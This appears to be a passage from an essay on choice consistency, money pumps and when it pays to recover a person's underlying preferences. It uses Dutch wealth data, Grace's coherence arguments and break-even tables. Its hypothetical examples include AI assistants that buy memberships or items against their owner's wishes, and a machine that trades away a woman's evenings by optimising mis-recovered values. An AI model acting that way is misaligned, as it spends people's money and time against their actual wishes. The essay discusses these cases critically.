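They measured consistency with 25 choices. In each, a participant divided points between two accounts, knowing that the computer would pay out one of them at random. The exchange rate between the accounts changed from one choice to the next. Suppose a woman can have up to 100 points in account X, up to 50 in Y, or any proportional mixture, and she takes 20 in X and 40 in Y. When the limits are reversed, she takes 40 in X and 20 in Y. Her choices contradict each other because, each time, the mixture she took the other time would have used only 80% of her budget. The contradiction disappears only if the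 observer treats her budgets as 20% smaller, so her consistency score is 0.8.

The average consistency score among 1,182 adults was 0.881. In the main analysis of wealth, which covered 517 households, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 18% more wealth. Median wealth in a wider group of 703 households was €93,000, and 18% of that is about €17,000. In the 2013 version of the paper, Choi and colleagues compared households with similar income, education and occupation. Also accounting for earlier income, attitudes to risk, conscientiousness or expected lifespan made little difference to the result. More consistent people were also more likely to own their homes, and Dutch tax law favours home ownership.

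But Choi and colleagues didn't test whether making people more consistent increases their wealth. The two may be linked because people with more money get more practice at financial decisions, or because some other ability helps people both save and choose consistently. A short test of resisting obvious but wrong answers also predicted wealth, and controlling for scores on it somewhat weakened the link between wealth and consistency.

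A high score doesn't show that someone has found her real values, either. A woman who puts all her points in account X every time scores a perfect 1, even when points in Y are cheaper and another split would give her a better gamble. The score tests only for a complete and transitive ranking, so it isn't evidence about whether obeying independence makes people richer.

Consistency in an experiment may also be a poor guide to consistency elsewhere. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave a similar task to 1,055 supermarket customers in southern China and compared the results with the customers' meat and vegetable purchases over two years. Consistency in the task was uncorrelated with consistency in purchases on all four measures. In a second experiment with 302 customers, people who were more consistent about risk tended to be more consistent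 about sharing money and choosing food. Consistency in a laboratory may therefore be a skill at laboratory tasks. However, the customers' tastes may also have changed with the seasons, which would make their purchases look inconsistent even if they made no mistakes.

We also can't learn much about an individual from these scores. Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022), in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, split each person's choices in the Dutch data into two halves and scored them separately. The agreement between the halves was 0.50, where 1 would be perfect. Noise in a measure usually makes a real relationship look weaker, so the true link with wealth could be stronger than it appears. But a score of 0.8 isn't enough reason for an observer to tell someone that she needs help.

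Instead, he has to estimate what she loses by looking at her own life. He can look for things she pays to do and then pays to undo, or plans she regularly abandons, and ask whether she sees these as losses.

### How much force a money pump has

The collector who would pay to end up with the stamp she started with may have a problem even if no dealer ever finds her, but how much effort she should put into solving it depends on how likely she is to lose money and how else she could avoid losing it. She could keep all three preferences and refuse to buy back a stamp she has just given up. Even if Gustafsson is right that this is irrational, she may think it worthwhile.

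The collector might also deny that she lost anything, because each exchange was worth 10 cents to her when she made it. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, doubts whether an agent with incoherent preferences must want to reform by its own standards. A traveler who buys a ticket to Paris and a ticket home ends up where she began with less money, but she wanted to see Paris. If the collector enjoyed having each stamp for a while, she is in the same position.

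If she didn't, she lost 30 cents for nothing. That judgement is easier to trust than her three preferences between stamps, because it compares outcomes that differ only in money. It gives her a reason to stop trading in circles, but not to drop any particular preference.

People can lose money this way without meeting a dealer. Grace imagines an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades him to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and finally accepts a $1 discount for limiting him to evenings. He now pays $6 a week, which is $52 a year more than the first membership, and gets less for it. The program's preferences favor a membership, a better membership and more money, but it weighs these differently each time it compares them.

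Grace treats arguments like these as describing an incentive. An agent that wastes money it would rather keep has a reason to change its preferences, if it notices the waste and is able to change them. The strength of the incentive depends on the case, and Grace points out that hundreds of thousands of years haven't been enough to make humans consistent. Grace adds that there may not be a well-defined correct way for an agent to repair its preferences.

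This matters because a consistent set of preferences can be worse than an inconsistent one. Arkes and colleagues make the point with beliefs. Someone who is 99% sure that HIV doesn't cause AIDS, and gives a 1% chance that it does, is consistent. Someone who gives a 99.9% chance that it does and a 1% chance that it doesn't is inconsistent, because the two add up to more than 100%, but is far closer to the truth. According to one estimate, the South African government's doubts about HIV led to some 330,000 deaths by delaying treatment. The collector runs a smaller version of this risk. If stamp A is the one she would miss, she could end her cycle by ranking it last, but she would lose the stamp to save 30 cents.

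If a money pump causes real and frequent losses, that is a good reason to look for a repair, but not to accept the first one found.

### What a wrong answer costs

A wrong answer does a person little harm if she notices and corrects it, but more if she believes it. In experiments on choice blindness, people who accepted a face they hadn't chosen were more likely to choose it later. If an expert tells someone that she really prefers cake, she may likewise come to prefer it, and then she won't complain about the mistake.

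The danger is greater when a machine acts on the answer. In the LessWrong exchange about whether preferences come first, one participant thought consistent values would be easier to build into a machine and wanted researchers to look for consistent values close to people's own.

The objector called this a very dangerous direction. He expected people to judge closeness by what was easy to program, and thought that optimising for values close to a person's own would move the result further and further from what that person wanted.

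The advocate of consistent values replied that consistency has large benefits because it lets us prove things about the machine. He thought the drawbacks were small, since consistency requires only an ordering of possible worlds, and the designer can put any world that seems acceptable at the top. A machine with unlimited power could then achieve any acceptable outcome that an inconsistent machine could. The objector found this interesting and said he would have to think about it.

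The advocate is right that a suitable ordering exists, but that doesn't help a designer who can't tell which one it is. A proof that the machine follows its ordering doesn't show that the ordering matches anyone's values. Real machines also have limited power, so they need to choose between gambles, and an ordering of worlds doesn't determine which gamble is better.

Some invented figures make the objector's worry about optimisation precise. Suppose an evening with friends is worth $100 to a woman, but only $80 according to the recovered values. Her machine finds work that pays her $90 for each evening she gives up. Each exchange counts as a $10 gain by the recovered values but leaves her $10 worse off by her own.

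| Evenings the machine can exchange in a year | Gain by the recovered values | Loss by her own values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $10 |
| 10 | $100 | $100 |
| 150 | $1,500 | $1,500 |

The recovered values are equally wrong in every row, but the loss grows with how much the machine can change. In practice the loss would probably grow faster, because she would likely value her last few evenings with friends more than the first few she gives up.

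The error does no harm if the work pays $60 or $120, since both sets of values agree about the exchange at those prices. A weak machine that picks between a few ordinary jobs might never come across one that pays $90. A powerful machine will search for such exchanges, because it rates them as improvements. The objector's second worry is therefore well founded for a machine that can search widely and act on what it finds, but much less serious for one that can only suggest a few options to someone who can turn them down. Whether his first worry is justified depends on who judges closeness, since the person herself has less reason than the programmers to confuse what she wants with what is easy to build.

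### A break-even case

Whether recovery pays can be worked out roughly, even if the figures are guesses. Suppose a conflict affects ten of a woman's choices each year and costs her $20 each time, or $200 a year. Resolving it would take $300 worth of her time, with a 10% risk of an error that costs her $500 once. The expected cost of the error is $50, so recovery pays for itself after

(300 + 0.10 × 500) / 200 = 1.75 years

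This assumes that recovery removes the whole loss, that any error is discovered and she corrects it, and that her values don't change in the meantime. The other rows of the table change one assumption at a time.

| Case | Expected cost of recovery | Saved each year | Years to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $350 | $200 | 1.75 |
| Recovery removes only half the loss | $350 | $100 | 3.5 |
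| Each affected choice costs $2 | $350 | $20 | 17.5 |
| The error would cost $50,000 | $5,300 | $200 | 26.5 |

It is worth spending more to learn before making a decision that is harder to reverse. The last row might describe someone who gives up a career because of a wrong answer and can't go back to it. Waiting a year costs her another $200, but if what she learns halves the risk of error to 5%, waiting reduces the expected cost of the error by $2,500.

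Suppose a company applies one woman's recovered ranking to 1,000 people with similar conflicts. If the ranking is as likely to be right for them as for her, the company saves them a total of $200,000 a year. The expected cost is the original $300 of time plus $50,000 from errors, so the project breaks even in about three months.

But these people now share one risk. If the company recovered each person's values separately, and the errors were unrelated, about 100 people would lose $500 each. With a single ranking, there is a 90% chance that nobody loses anything and a 10% chance that all 1,000 people lose $500 each, a total of $500,000. The average loss is the same in both cases, but a company that tries this only once has no later attempts to offset a bad result.

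People also differ, so the ranking may be wrong for some of them. If it is wrong for 400 of the 1,000, they lose $200,000 in total and save nothing, while the other 600 save $120,000 a year. Including the original $300, the project then takes about 1.7 years to break even. Even after that, the 400 might reasonably object to losing money so that the others can save.

### Acting without a full ranking

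The observer may be able to avoid most of the loss without recovering the person's terminal values. One way is to follow Bernheim and Rangel's cautious rule and act only where all the person's preferences agree. Thoma defends this rule in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2020) without assuming that people have hidden rankings. On this account, choices that agree show which option a person's underlying desires favour. If Joe's choice depends on the display, and he hasn't misunderstood anything, his desires may be too vague to favour either food, so an economist should leave them unranked.

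The rule does allow others to correct a person who misunderstands her options. Thoma sees a possible objection, which is that it isn't obvious why economists should defer to people who are wrong about what is good for them but not to people who are wrong about how to get it. For the observer, the main drawback is practical, because the rule protects the woman in the break-even case from new mistakes but leaves her ten costly choices as they were.

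Robert Sugden, who helped develop the criticism of the inner rational agent, thinks economists should stop ranking a person's options. Under his opportunity criterion, from *The Community of Advantage* (2018), a person is better off whenever she can choose everything she could before and something more. A cafeteria that adds fruit to a counter of cakes therefore makes Joe better off, whatever he eats. Sugden addresses his advice to citizens rather than to a planner acting on their behalf, and he thinks each citizen can see that more opportunity is in her interest, however her preferences change.

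The criterion can't compare a counter of cake and fruit with one of fruit and soup, because neither includes everything on the other. It also doesn't settle which food the director should put at the front. Thoma argues that Sugden's criticisms don't justify going this far, since the cautious rule survives them and can still rank some options. Some people also want fewer opportunities. The woman who expects to take the small reward on day 5 might gladly pay someone to remove it, just as Beth took a longer route to avoid the doughnut shop, but removing it is no improvement by Sugden's criterion.

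Keeping options open is sensible when nobody knows which preference will last. A person who can't decide between two careers may do well to take a course that qualifies her for both, as long as the course doesn't cost more than having the choice is worth.

The observer can also ask again at each decision. Suppose each question takes $5 worth of the woman's time and prevents the $20 loss. Asking then saves her $150 a year from the start. Recovery saves $200 a year but costs $350 first, so it overtakes asking only after

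350 / (200 − 150) = 7 years

Asking also limits the effect of a bad answer to one choice. It works less well if she is hard to reach or the decisions are frequent and small. It also isn't neutral when her preferences depend on when she is asked. If the observer asks the impatient woman on day 5 which reward she wants, he has already sided with her day-5 preference.

### Conditions for trying

Recovery is worth attempting when:

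- the conflict affects many choices or a few important ones, and the person herself regards the result as a loss
- something besides consistency favours one way of resolving it, such as a false belief, a revision she has kept to or a wish she endorses
- she would notice a wrong answer and could reverse its effects before they did much harm
- asking her each time or leaving her options open would cost more, or work much less well.

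The Allais chooser seldom meets the first condition. Taking option A lowers her average winnings by $390,000, but a cautious person with consistent preferences might take it too, so that loss can't be attributed to inconsistency. Her inconsistency loses her money only if someone offers her the right series of trades, which few people will ever encounter. The second condition is doubtful as well, because the experiments gave only weak evidence that people see their violations of independence as mistakes. Showing her the table of tickets is worthwhile, since it takes only a few minutes. If she changes her mind, as Savage did, the inconsistency is resolved. If she doesn't, the observer should leave both preferences alone.

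The person who takes the early reward has more to gain. Suppose the small reward is $20 and the large one $40, and she gives in ten times a year. If she counts each lapse as a loss, she loses $200 a year, as in the break-even case. The observer needs to know which preference she endorses, not how steeply she discounts the future, and he should ask her on day 5 as well as on day 0. If she wishes on both days that she would wait, he can help her set up a commitment she can cancel with some notice, such as an account that takes two days to release her money. The delay gets her past the temptation, and she can still cancel if the commitment turns out to be a mistake. If on day 5 she thinks her earlier self was too strict, the second condition fails, and he has no good reason to favor either day's preference.

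Someone who delegates decisions to an AI system has the strongest reason to try, because the system may make purchases based on conflicting preferences before she notices the conflict. In another of Grace's examples, a person refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and her AI then buys her one for $15 because it values red balls more on Tuesdays. The AI's preferences may be consistent, but she and the AI together have wasted money. Settling how much she will pay for things she buys often would be worthwhile, since a mistake would be small and she would see it on her next bill.

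For other decisions, the system can compare the cost of asking with the risk of acting alone. If a question takes $5 worth of her time, the system should act without asking only when the chance of an error multiplied by its cost is less than $5. If the chance of an error is 10%, the mistake must cost less than $50. For a $500 mistake, the chance must be below 1%, and for a $50,000 mistake, below one in 10,000. No method of inferring values has shown that kind of accuracy, so the system should ask her before it sells her house or resigns from her job on her behalf. If her answers conflict, it should show her both and wait.
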